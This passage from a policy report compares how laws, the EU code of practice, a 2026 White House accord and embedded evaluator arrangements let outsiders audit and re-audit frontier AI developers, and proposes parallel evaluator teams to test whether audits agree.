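| Re-audit of a sample | No | No, but the state can suspend auditors | No, but the state can investigate complaints |

AB 1405 comes closest to allowing re-audits, because it requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. A regulator could use those records to check whether a verdict followed from the evidence, but not to learn what the auditor failed to look for. The law also bans auditors from evaluating their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit.

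### Voluntary commitments and embedded evaluators

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories with the most powerful models to use qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access and time. There are exceptions, such as when a developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. The code requires up-to-date methods, but not a common set of tests or surprise visits. The AI Act separately allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Office could use this power for re-audits, but it is not required to re-audit a regular sample of models.

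Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so even a demanding protocol or access rule would depend on the companies' continued cooperation. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own law only if the federal rule requires audits at least roughly as strict.

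The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which it had not published when the advocacy group ARI organised its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). If developers know the terms but the public does not, secrecy doesn't stop developers from preparing for the reviews, and outsiders can't judge whether the reviews are consistent or thorough.

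Embedding evaluators gives them more access than any other current arrangement. Anthropic has taken in a METR team, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. An embedded team does not need to announce visits, and the developer may find it hard to predict which document or experiment the team will look at next. But the arrangement has no shared protocol, and a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it.

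The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

If developers admitted several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum has requested, it would be possible to check whether a second team reaches the same conclusions as the first. Neither a legal requirement nor deep access would show this. Two embedded teams could examine the same part of a company for a month and submit separate reports to an overseer before comparing them. They could spend the rest of the year on different leads.
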